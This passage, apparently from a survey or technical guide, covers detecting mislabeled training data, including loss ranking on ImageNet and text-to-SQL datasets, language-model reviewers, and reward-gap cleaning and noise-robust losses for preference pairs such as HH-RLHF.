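| The model's label is right | 165 | 32 | 2,400 | 40% |
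| Both labels are right | 122 | 91 | 4,800 | 15% |
| Neither label is right | 99 | 37 | 2,200 | 26% |
| Any label problem | 386 | 160 | 9,400 | 24% |

More than half of the problems among the unflagged images were pictures with two valid labels. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard on it and is labeled "desk", a model can give "desk" a fair probability, so the label will not look suspicious. A team that only wants to find clear mistakes may not mind missing these, and would find the 40% recall more relevant. That figure is rough because the estimate of missed corrections rests on 32 images, and sampling error in that number alone could put the recall between about a third and a half.

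*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides an independent check using ReImageNet, a complete new annotation of the same 50,000 images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes this annotation, in which seven trained annotators marked every object that a person would notice at first sight. Guo counted an original label as wrong only if its class was not among the marked objects, so either label was correct for a photograph with two valid labels. By this rule, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then flagged images that published models misclassified, gradually raising the number of models that had to fail on an image before it was flagged. Recall is the hit rate times the share of images flagged, divided by 11.1%.

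| Flagged images | Share of all images | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% | about 60% |
| Misclassified by all of four models | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% |
| Misclassified by all of 66 models | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

With four models, Guo flagged about the same share of images as Northcutt and colleagues and caught a similar share of the wrong labels. Flagging fewer images raises the hit rate but lowers recall, so a team that reports only its hit rate can make almost any ranking look good by reviewing just the top-ranked images.

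Guo also ranked the images by the 66 models' average probability for the given label, which is close to loss ranking. Of the lowest-scoring 3.8%, 58% had wrong labels. These were mostly the same images that all 66 models misclassified. Among the images that all 66 misclassified, another 26% had correct labels but showed several labeled objects, and only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object. Hard but correctly labeled examples, which a careless cleanup would delete, were therefore a small minority of the lowest-scoring images.

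### How the review screen affects the verdict

Crowd workers and experts reviewed the same 934 flagged ImageNet images. The crowd chose the model's label for 205 images, compared with 165 for the experts. The experts chose "neither" for 99 images, compared with 53 for the crowd. One photograph was labeled "tick", and the model favored "scorpion". The workers chose "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts sometimes knew a better answer than the two labels offered.

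Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen, may also contribute. A worker who can tell that the animal is not a tick may accept "scorpion" because it is the only other name on the screen. But the experts saw the same two labels, so the difference between the groups probably comes from knowledge and time. If the suggestions swayed both groups equally, this comparison would not show it.

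Volkov and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own work, since their annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions beside each image. In an earlier case study, the annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, and in about half the cases they adopted its answer or added it to theirs. Many of these changes were presumably corrections, but some may have been deference to the model, and we cannot tell which from the study's design.

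Reviewers sometimes can't determine the correct label from the picture alone. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A reviewer with five seconds to choose between two options would be unlikely to reach that answer.

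The wording of the question matters too. Penquitt and colleagues compared three ways of asking a crowd to review pedestrian boxes in the KITTI driving dataset. In the fastest version, 11 people answered whether the object was a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds of annotators' time per box and introduced several hundred new errors. The second version asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, which took 57 seconds. Collecting extra answers for disputed boxes raised the time to 78 seconds. The slower versions introduced far fewer errors, while low-quality review introduced more errors than it removed. The slower versions also collected two to three times as many answers, so the clearer questions may explain only part of the improvement.

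### Blind relabeling and adjudication

Blind relabeling protects against anchoring because the reviewer labels the example before seeing the given label or the model's suggestion, and the answers are compared only afterwards. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) provides an example from medicine, using MedCalc-Bench, a dataset that tests the calculation of clinical scores. Language-model agents recalculated the answers, and a program selected the cases where the new and original answers differed most. Physicians then calculated those scores themselves instead of approving a proposed answer. The researchers concluded that a substantial fraction of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

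Reviewers make mistakes even when they work blind. Guo had one annotator blindly label images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that a model had repeatedly failed to classify. Among the images from outside ImageNet itself, the annotator's labels implied that 41% of the existing labels were wrong. After correcting for errors the annotator had likely missed, Guo estimated 57%.

Experiments with language models show more directly that checking records can reduce the effect of wrong ones but also introduce new errors. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model decided new requests with the help of earlier cases and their recorded outcomes. A wrong recorded outcome could change the new decision. The researchers then had a model decide the earlier cases again without seeing the outcomes, which removed most of the change caused by wrong records. However,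 even when all the records were correct, adding this check changed between 22% and 30% of the decisions, compared with 15% when the researchers reran the original procedure.

Keeping the label visible worked better in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), which concerns translations of English sentences into formal logic. A language model did better when it judged and repaired the existing translation than when it wrote and judged a new one. About 42% of the existing translations were wrong, but they evidently still contained useful information. Neither experiment compares people who saw a suggestion with people who did not, so the size of the anchoring effect in human review remains uncertain. A cautious routine is for the reviewer to record a blind answer before seeing the other labels. This keeps the judgment independent while still using any information the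 old label may add.

Whatever the screen shows, reviewers will disagree about some examples. Adjudication is the step that settles these cases, either through discussion or through a third reviewer. How often a team needs it depends heavily on the material:

- In the logic translations of Brunello and colleagues, two reviewers with mathematical training disagreed about the correctness of the label for 9.1% of the examples in the FOLIO dataset and 7% in MALLS.
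- *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) reports that two native speakers of Luxembourgish agreed on 414 of 500 sentences when they checked labels for names of people, places and the like.
- Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, had two people review each suspect label in a collection of fact-checking examples, and initial agreement was only 52.4%.

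The fact-checking figure is low partly because the examples were all ones whose labels had already conflicted with language models' answers. Seo and colleagues rechecked 106 examples on which the two reviewers had given opposite verdicts but neither had found the case debatable, since such a disagreement probably meant that at least one reviewer had made a mistake, not that the example was ambiguous. They also rechecked 65 examples on which the reviewers agreed about the verdict but not about whether the case was debatable.

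Discussion doesn't always produce a usable answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired test of AI agents that build data pipelines, removed some reference answers because human experts disagreed on the correct interpretation. Removing them is better than forcing a consensus, which would make unclear labels look certain.

Even two complete relabelings of the same dataset can differ. ReImageNet puts the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set at 11.1%, while an older relabeling called ReaL puts it at 15.7%. According to Guo, the two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. Hit rates from different studies may therefore differ by several percentage points because of the reviewers alone.

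### Language models as reviewers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models for the first round of review. Loss ranking gives the human reviewer a number and perhaps an alternative label. A language model can also give a reason, which the reviewer can check.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks labels in datasets that pair a question about a database with a query in SQL, the standard database language. The query is the label, and running it should answer the question. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tests the label by running up to 30 rounds of its own queries, then writes a report. One question was about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the labeled query used a column for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.

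Two people checked each flagged example independently, and a group of four settled the disagreements. They confirmed 228 of 274 flags (83%) in the BIRD Mini-Dev dataset and 70 of 79 (89%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider, or roughly $1 and $2 per confirmed error, excluding the experts' pay.

These hit rates are higher than the 41% for ImageNet, but the datasets also contain far more errors. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider examples, so an expert picking examples at random would find an error more than half the time. The definition of an error is also broad and includes ambiguous questions, which appeared in nearly 30% of the faulty BIRD examples. The agent's recall is more impressive. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev by human SQL experts reported 161 faulty examples. The agent found 138 of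 these (86%) and another 90 that the audit had not reported.

The fact-checking audit by Seo and colleagues shows how much a hit rate depends on whether ambiguous examples count. The task was to decide whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged 1,749 examples, and in 40% of them at least one model contradicted the human label. Other language models then judged the reasoning behind these contradictions and kept only the cases where it seemed complete, coherent and sound. That left 344 examples for people to review, at about four minutes each. Of these, 117 had a wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were model errors. The hit rate is 34% if only wrong labels count and 80% if ambiguous examples count too. Nobody reviewed the unflagged examples by hand, so the recall is unknown.

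A very high hit rate can also come mostly from faults other than wrong labels. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model identified faulty questions with a hit rate of 98%. About 30 questions were faulty, but 93% of the faults were in the automatic grading, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". Only about one question had a wrong answer in the key and about one was ambiguous, far too few to measure how well the model finds wrong labels.

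Truong and colleagues' main method is closer to loss ranking, because it uses many models' answers instead of one model's output. Models that do well on the rest of the test should also tend to do well on a sound question. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may do worse than weak ones. In each of nine benchmarks, the researchers flagged the 50 questions whose results fit least well with those of the other questions, and people with relevant knowledge reviewed them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision of the dataset had missed.

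Language models seem most useful as reviewers when they can test a label instead of just reading it, as Jin and colleagues' agent did by running queries. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) suggests the same for mathematics in formal notation. A numerical check flagged 41 statements that one dataset had marked as correct, and expert review found defects in all 41. In another dataset, 8 of 12 flagged statements had defects. A language model that checked the meaning of the statements had missed many of these defects.

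Reviewers can't check the labels of most photographs by running code. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a model misclassified them, Guo's two vision-language models (language models that also accept images) marked 4.0% of the labels as wrong. Based on a human annotator's blind labels, the share was 10%, and the models had missed most of these errors.

Evidence from data meant for training is more limited. *LAMUS* (2026) presents a corpus of sentences from US court decisions for training and testing programs that analyze legal arguments. A GPT-based check flagged a sentence if the model's label differed from the annotator's or if the model was confident in an alternative label. People then reread the flagged sentences in their full legal context. The number of mislabeled sentences fell by nearly one-fifth, so about four-fifths of the errors remained if that figure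 is taken literally.

Some teams also let the model make corrections. Brunello and colleagues had a model mark each logic translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and replace the ones it did not accept with its own versions. They then simulated a perfect reviewer who started with the uncertain cases. In their sample of 100 examples from MALLS, 90% of the labels were correct after the reviewer checked 5%, compared with 76% for review in random order. But 42 of the 100 labels were wrong at the start, and five reviews can correct at most five of them, so most of the improvement came from the model's rewrites. On a control set of 213 translations known to be correct, the same procedure damaged up to 5% of the labels. Unreviewed rewrites are therefore a poor choice when only 2 or 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong.

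## Ranking preference pairs with a reward model

Loss ranking needs no new score for preference data, because the loss on a preference pair depends only on the difference between the rewards the model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. Measuring how many of the highest-loss pairs are mislabeled is harder, because nobody has a reliable set of correct labels for human preferences.

### From reward gap to loss

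Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let g be the reward gap:

g = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The probability that a person would prefer the chosen response is then:

p = σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The usual cross-entropy loss is therefore:

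loss = −ln σ(g) = ln(1 + e^−g)

The loss falls as g rises, so sorting pairs from highest loss to lowest is the same as sorting them from lowest gap to highest. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so a loss above 0.69 means the model scores the rejected response higher. When the gap is strongly negative, the loss is very close to the gap's absolute value.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The gaps are averages over ten reward models, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

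| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study strategies | −5.86 | 0.003 | 5.86 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

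The first label looks like a mistake, and a reviewer would probably reverse it in seconds. In the second pair, the two responses are nearly the same question, so neither choice would be an error. The third label is clearly right.

With several reward models, a team has to choose between averaging the gaps and averaging the losses. Suppose two models give one pair gaps of −3 and 3, and both give another pair a gap of −0.5. The second pair has the lower mean gap (−0.5 against 0), but the first has the higher mean loss (1.55 against 0.97). Averaging the gaps, as Wang and colleagues did, favors pairs whose labels look wrong under all the models. Averaging the losses can move a pair up the list because of a high loss from just one model.

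### Ten reward models on one dataset

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the same HH-RLHF pairs in a different random order each time. They then computed each training pair's mean gap across the ten models. The mean gap was negative for about 25% of the pairs. For these pairs, the models on average gave a higher score to the response that the crowd worker had rejected, even though they had been trained on the worker's choice.

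These are training losses, not held-out ones, but the models saw each pair only once, which limits memorization. In a longer run, training and validation accuracy rose almost together during the first epoch, and after that only training accuracy kept improving. Training for several epochs would therefore probably produce fewer negative gaps, even with the same number of wrong labels. Using ten models instead of one reduces the randomness from training, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the annotators repeat.

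The researchers checked what the gap indicates using validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by mean gap, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% in the highest group.

If GPT-4 were always right, reviewers of the lowest group would have a hit rate of about 84%, twice the 41% that experts found among flagged ImageNet photographs. This is encouraging, but the lowest 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the 25% with negative gaps. GPT-4 and the reward models may also agree partly because, as language models, they favor the same things, such as long answers.

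#### Flipping the lowest pairs

The researchers next divided the training data into ten equal groups by mean gap and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two groups were right about half the time. The other groups produced good models, although the group with the highest gaps did not produce the best one. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, validation accuracy improved considerably.

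They took this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but much of the result follows from how they formed the groups. Labels with a low gap go against the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them will learn the opposite pattern, and flipping them restores the usual one. This would happen whether the crowd workers had clicked the wrong button or had an unusual but sincere preference.

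A fairer test is to train on the full dataset with the suspect labels flipped or softened. Softening, or label smoothing, treats a label as correct with a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues compared models trained this way with an ordinary reward model on three versions of the validation set: one with the original human labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. The ordinary model scored higher on the human labels. On the other two versions its accuracy fluctuated, while the accuracy of the models trained on flipped or softened labels was stable and higher overall.

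The researchers conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to errors in the human labels. They may well be right, but their conclusion assumes that GPT-4 was right whenever it disagreed with a person. The third version of the set can't confirm this, because it leaves out every disputed pair. GPT-4 also judged the language models that the researchers trained with these reward models. It found a marked improvement on 100 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses, and a smaller one on 100 ordinary requests for help. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation incomplete and "less rigorous".

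### Remove or flip?

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) ran a much broader comparison, PrefCleanBench. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it still has a reward gap because it scores each response as β ln(π/π_ref). Here π is the probability that the model now gives the response, π_ref is the probability it gave before DPO training, and β is a constant.

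One method, which follows Wang and colleagues, averages the reward gaps from eight models trained on the dataset, then removes or flips the pairs with the lowest averages. Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. A second method uses GPT-4o to score both responses and marks the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. A third takes a vote among six public reward models that were not trained on the dataset for this purpose.

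Another reward model, which was not used in the cleaning, scored the finished language models' responses. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
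| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Majority of six models, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority of six models, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |

Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the methods came in both versions, and across the four datasets removal had the higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. This is partly because flipping also changes labels that were correct. If 60 of 100 flagged pairs have wrong labels, flipping all 100 corrects those 60 but makes the other 40 wrong, while removing all 100 eliminates the 60 wrong labels without adding new ones. When fewer than half of the flagged pairs are wrong, flipping adds more errors than it fixes.

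This also helps reconcile the benchmark with the results of Wang and colleagues, who gained from flipping labels. GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels among their lowest 500 validation pairs, but with only 46% near a gap of zero. Flipping the lowest 30 or 40% of HH-RLHF includes many pairs whose gaps are not negative. The training also differed. Yeh and Li first trained the language model to imitate the chosen responses, so flipping a label also changed which text the model learned to write.

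Flipping the label cannot fix some flagged pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six-model vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have a clear question or instruction. Many flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so the pair would still be a poor example with its label reversed.

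#### How well removal by reward gap worked

Removing pairs by reward gap gave modest results. The average reward rose by 0.33 on HH-RLHF and by less on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, it fell below the uncleaned score at every share of pairs removed: 3.99 at 10%, 3.89 at 20%, 3.84 at 30% and 3.73 at 40%. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. HH-RLHF was the only dataset where removal by gap scored higher than no cleaning with all three models.

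GPT-4o also compared the responses of the cleaned and uncleaned models on 200 prompts. The UltraFeedback model with the lower average reward won or tied 68% of the time. This figure counts ties as wins, so two equally good models could both score above 50%.

Removing the pairs flagged by a vote of six outside reward models gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. These models don't share the annotators' biases, so they can catch mistakes that a model trained on the dataset would have learned. Cleaning HH-RLHF with them took less than 6 hours on four H200 graphics processors, compared with up to 16 hours for the reward-gap method and about $350 in fees for GPT-4o. Part of the advantage may come from how the results were scored, though, because public reward models probably resemble one another more than they resemble the annotators.

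A higher reward after cleaning doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. One method in the benchmark ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts to which a tagging program had assigned the most topics. It scored 6.720 on HH-RLHF and 7.034 on PKU-SafeRLHF, better than removal by reward gap on both. A smaller dataset with better prompts can evidently improve a model even if its labels are no more accurate.

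Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth, they cannot measure recall or the share of correct labels that a method flags by mistake. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

### How many preference labels are wrong?

Estimates of the error rate vary too much to all be measuring the same thing. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanlab software on five datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another set with human labels, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

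The 39% is apparently a share of individual responses, not of pairs with the wrong response marked as chosen. Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, and they count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Yeh and Li list. A decent response that lost to an excellent one would then look mislabeled, as would a poor response that beat a worse one, even though both labels are correct as comparisons. The figure therefore mostly shows how hard it is to tell the outcome of a comparison from only one of the two responses.

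Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public datasets with an outside reward model, FsfairX. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. It disagreed with fewer labels in the fifth, which consists of programming tasks, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to recognize. Judging both responses together therefore makes the labels of 20 to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs suspect, whereas cleanlab's measure flagged 6.1% of examples. Neither figure is an error rate, because the outside model also makes mistakes and many pairs have two responses of similar quality.

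A team that removes a fixed share of its data still needs some estimate of how many labels are wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong and the team removes 20% of the pairs, at least 70% of the labels it discards are correct. This may be why removal by reward gap did badly on UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering on reward alone or prompt quality alone was not enough. They combined several signals to build a mixture of the five datasets that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on important benchmarks.

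### Losses that give suspect pairs less weight

A team can also leave every pair in the dataset and change the loss, so that pairs with suspicious labels have less influence. Suppose a label is wrong with probability ε. The label in the dataset then has probability (1 − ε)p if it is right, plus ε(1 − p) if someone reversed it, and the loss becomes:

loss = −ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε = 0.1, this loss cannot exceed 2.30, however negative the gap is. The pair with the study question has a loss of 2.28 instead of 5.86.

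A pair's pull is how strongly it pushes the model during training to widen the gap in favor of the chosen response. The pull is 1 − p for the ordinary loss and 0.9 − p for label smoothing, which here trains toward a fixed probability of 0.9. The table compares the three losses on examples from Wang and colleagues.

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Loss with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
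| −5.86 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.022 |
| 0.0027 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9.16 | 0.0001 | −0.10 | 0.0001 |

Under the ordinary loss, the pair that is almost certainly mislabeled has the strongest pull of the three. Label smoothing hardly changes that. It mainly stops the model from becoming too confident about clear cases, which is why the last pair's pull is negative. The third loss gives the suspect pair almost no pull, so its effect on training is closer to removing the pair than to flipping it.

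#### Reliability of the annotator

RE-PO, a method by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, uses this loss with a separate error rate for each annotator. If annotator k has reliability η, the probability that a given label of theirs is correct is:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Training alternates between two steps. The first computes w for each pair from the current model and the current reliabilities. The second uses w as a soft label to update the model, and moves each annotator's reliability toward the average w of that person's labels. The formula can also be written as w = σ(g + ln[η/(1 − η)]), which shows how it relates to loss ranking. With one annotator, sorting by w gives the same order as sorting by reward gap. With several, sorting by w moves the labels of less reliable annotators toward the top of the review list. At a reliability of 0.9, w falls below one half when the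 gap is below −2.2, and w is 0.025 for the study question.

The method does not flip the pair, although Cao and colleagues say that such a low w turns training toward the opposite preference. The pull is w − p, which stays slightly positive for any reliability above 0.5.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference answers, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama 3 model. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3%, respectively. RE-PO was not always the best choice with other training methods. The Mistral model's 7-point gain also depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points.

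The training data in those tests did not identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as one person's. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the gains over DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, since it would then assign high confidence to the wrong labels. It would also give less weight to labels from an annotator with consistent but unusual preferences.

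#### Features of the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss but estimates ε separately for each pair, based on the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the language model assigns to them, and the absolute value of the reward gap. When the estimate is above 0.5, the method treats the label as flipped and the pair's pull reverses. At exactly 0.5, the pair has no influence.

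The reported gains over DPO are large. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, the method correctly ranked 70.8% of test pairs using Pythia-1B, a small model, compared with 51.9% for DPO. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 78.9% and 65.0%.

However, these flips were simulated in a way that suited the method. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features of the pair, and their detector used the same type of formula, limited to the features that describe length. They had also removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest rating differences before planting the errors, which left the clearer cases. Without planted errors, their method raised accuracy from DPO's 68.2% to 73.1%, but the quality of the responses was about the same (a win rate of 66.9% against 67.0%).

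#### Leaving examples unmatched

Pan and colleagues take a different approach, based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labeled examples with the model's predictions. The cost of matching example i with the prediction for example j is:

cost(i, j) = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

The first term is the distance between the two texts in a fixed numerical representation. The second is the loss of the prediction r̂_j against the label r_i. The total is small if some similar text has a prediction that fits the label, and large if the label conflicts with the predictions for all similar texts. The method matches only a share κ of the data, starting with the smallest totals overall, and the unmatched examples have no effect on that training step. The best κ was roughly 1 minus the noise rate, which a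 team would have to estimate.

In tests with planted errors, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063. The best of the 15 other methods for noisy labels achieved most of the same gain, reaching 0.066. Pan and colleagues chose three datasets in which cleanlab had flagged few labels, and did not use HH-RLHF or SHP. They note that SelectiveRM assumes correct labels are more consistent with their neighbors than wrong ones, which is not true when the errors follow a pattern.

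### Swapped labels shrink the gap before they harm accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. This figure can fall only slightly even when many training labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF pairs and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa, a small model with 86 million parameters, was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped.

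The average reward gap shrank much faster. According to a curve fitted to the results, the gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and when 32.6% were swapped for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). These swaps were in addition to whatever errors HH-RLHF already contained.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 90% of people would prefer response A to response B. A well-trained reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If someone swaps 30% of such labels at random, only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them still favor A, and the lead falls to ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66. Swapping about 19% of the labels is enough to halve the lead. But A stays ahead until the share of swapped labels reaches 50%, so a model with enough data would still rank the two responses correctly, and its accuracy would not change.

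Noise spread evenly over the data need not ruin the loss ranking. In the example, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the loss for the wrong label, which favors B, from 2.30 to 1.08 and raises the loss for a label favoring A from 0.11 to 0.42. The wrong label still ranks higher. But a fixed cutoff is less reliable, because a rule such as "review every pair with a loss above 2" would flag this wrong label in clean data and miss it in noisy data.

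In practice, reward models are trained on limited data, and label noise makes their rankings worse. With 10% of the labels swapped, Wu's models changed which response they scored higher on 11% of pairs. This is far more than the small change in accuracy suggests, because changes from right to wrong were largely offset by changes from wrong to right. The scores also became more dependent on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels carried no information. A reward model trained on very noisy data would therefore tend to flag pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. If reviewers see mostly such pairs at the top of their list, they should suspect a problem with the model before assuming the annotators made mistakes.

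Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways. Swapping the pairs with the highest gaps left most of the reward signal intact, while swapping those with the lowest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is hard to reconcile with the gains Wang and colleagues reported from flipping their lowest-gap pairs. The results may be compatible if most of the pairs Wu swapped had gaps near zero, where flipping has no clear benefit. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to flip many low-gap pairs without checking a sample by hand.

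Swapped labels also harm the language model's output. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best response to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. When half the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than responses chosen at random. Yet the noisy reward model's scores for its picks rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

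Statistical tests on the gaps can reveal the noise. Wu could detect even the 10% level by comparing several models trained from different random starting points. But such tests need models trained on labels known to be clean, or some other trusted reference. A team with one dataset of unknown quality has neither. A small average gap does not by itself show that labels are noisy, because gaps also vary with the size of the model and how close the responses are.

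Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback's ratings that no such measurement detected. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading through the data, months after the dataset's release.

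## Human review of flagged preference pairs

Reversing the label cannot fix every flagged pair. In HelpSteer2, for example, the problem with some pairs was a poor prompt. A reviewer therefore has to work out what is wrong with a pair before changing anything.

### What careful rereading finds

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory who knew HH-RLHF well relabel 160 of its pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The pairs were drawn at random rather than by loss ranking, so the results estimate how common problems are across the dataset. For each pair, the reviewers could mark the chosen response as better, the rejected response as better, both as good or both as bad. They decided for themselves what "better" meant, as the original crowd workers had.

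A majority of reviewers judged the rejected response better in 25% of the pairs and both responses bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, either share could range from about 18% to 32% because of sampling error alone.

The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.46. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (P − P_chance)/(1 − P_chance)

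Here P is how often two reviewers give the same answer. The chance level depends on how common each answer is. With a quarter of the answers "rejected is better" and a quarter "both are bad", a kappa of 0.46 means two reviewers agreed on roughly 60 to 66% of the pairs.

Yeh and colleagues then read the reviewers' notes on the problem pairs and identified six causes. They report how common each cause was among pairs with low agreement and among pairs whose responses were both bad.

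| Source | Example | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling mistake | The user wants more ideas for dates, and the chosen response only talks about inventing a board game | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective request without context | Two lists of things to do in San Diego, one for shoppers and one for families | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One response recommends e-book programs at once, and the other first asks about budget and format | 29% | 25% |
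| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people in a new city | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | Both help the user plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | Neither response understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

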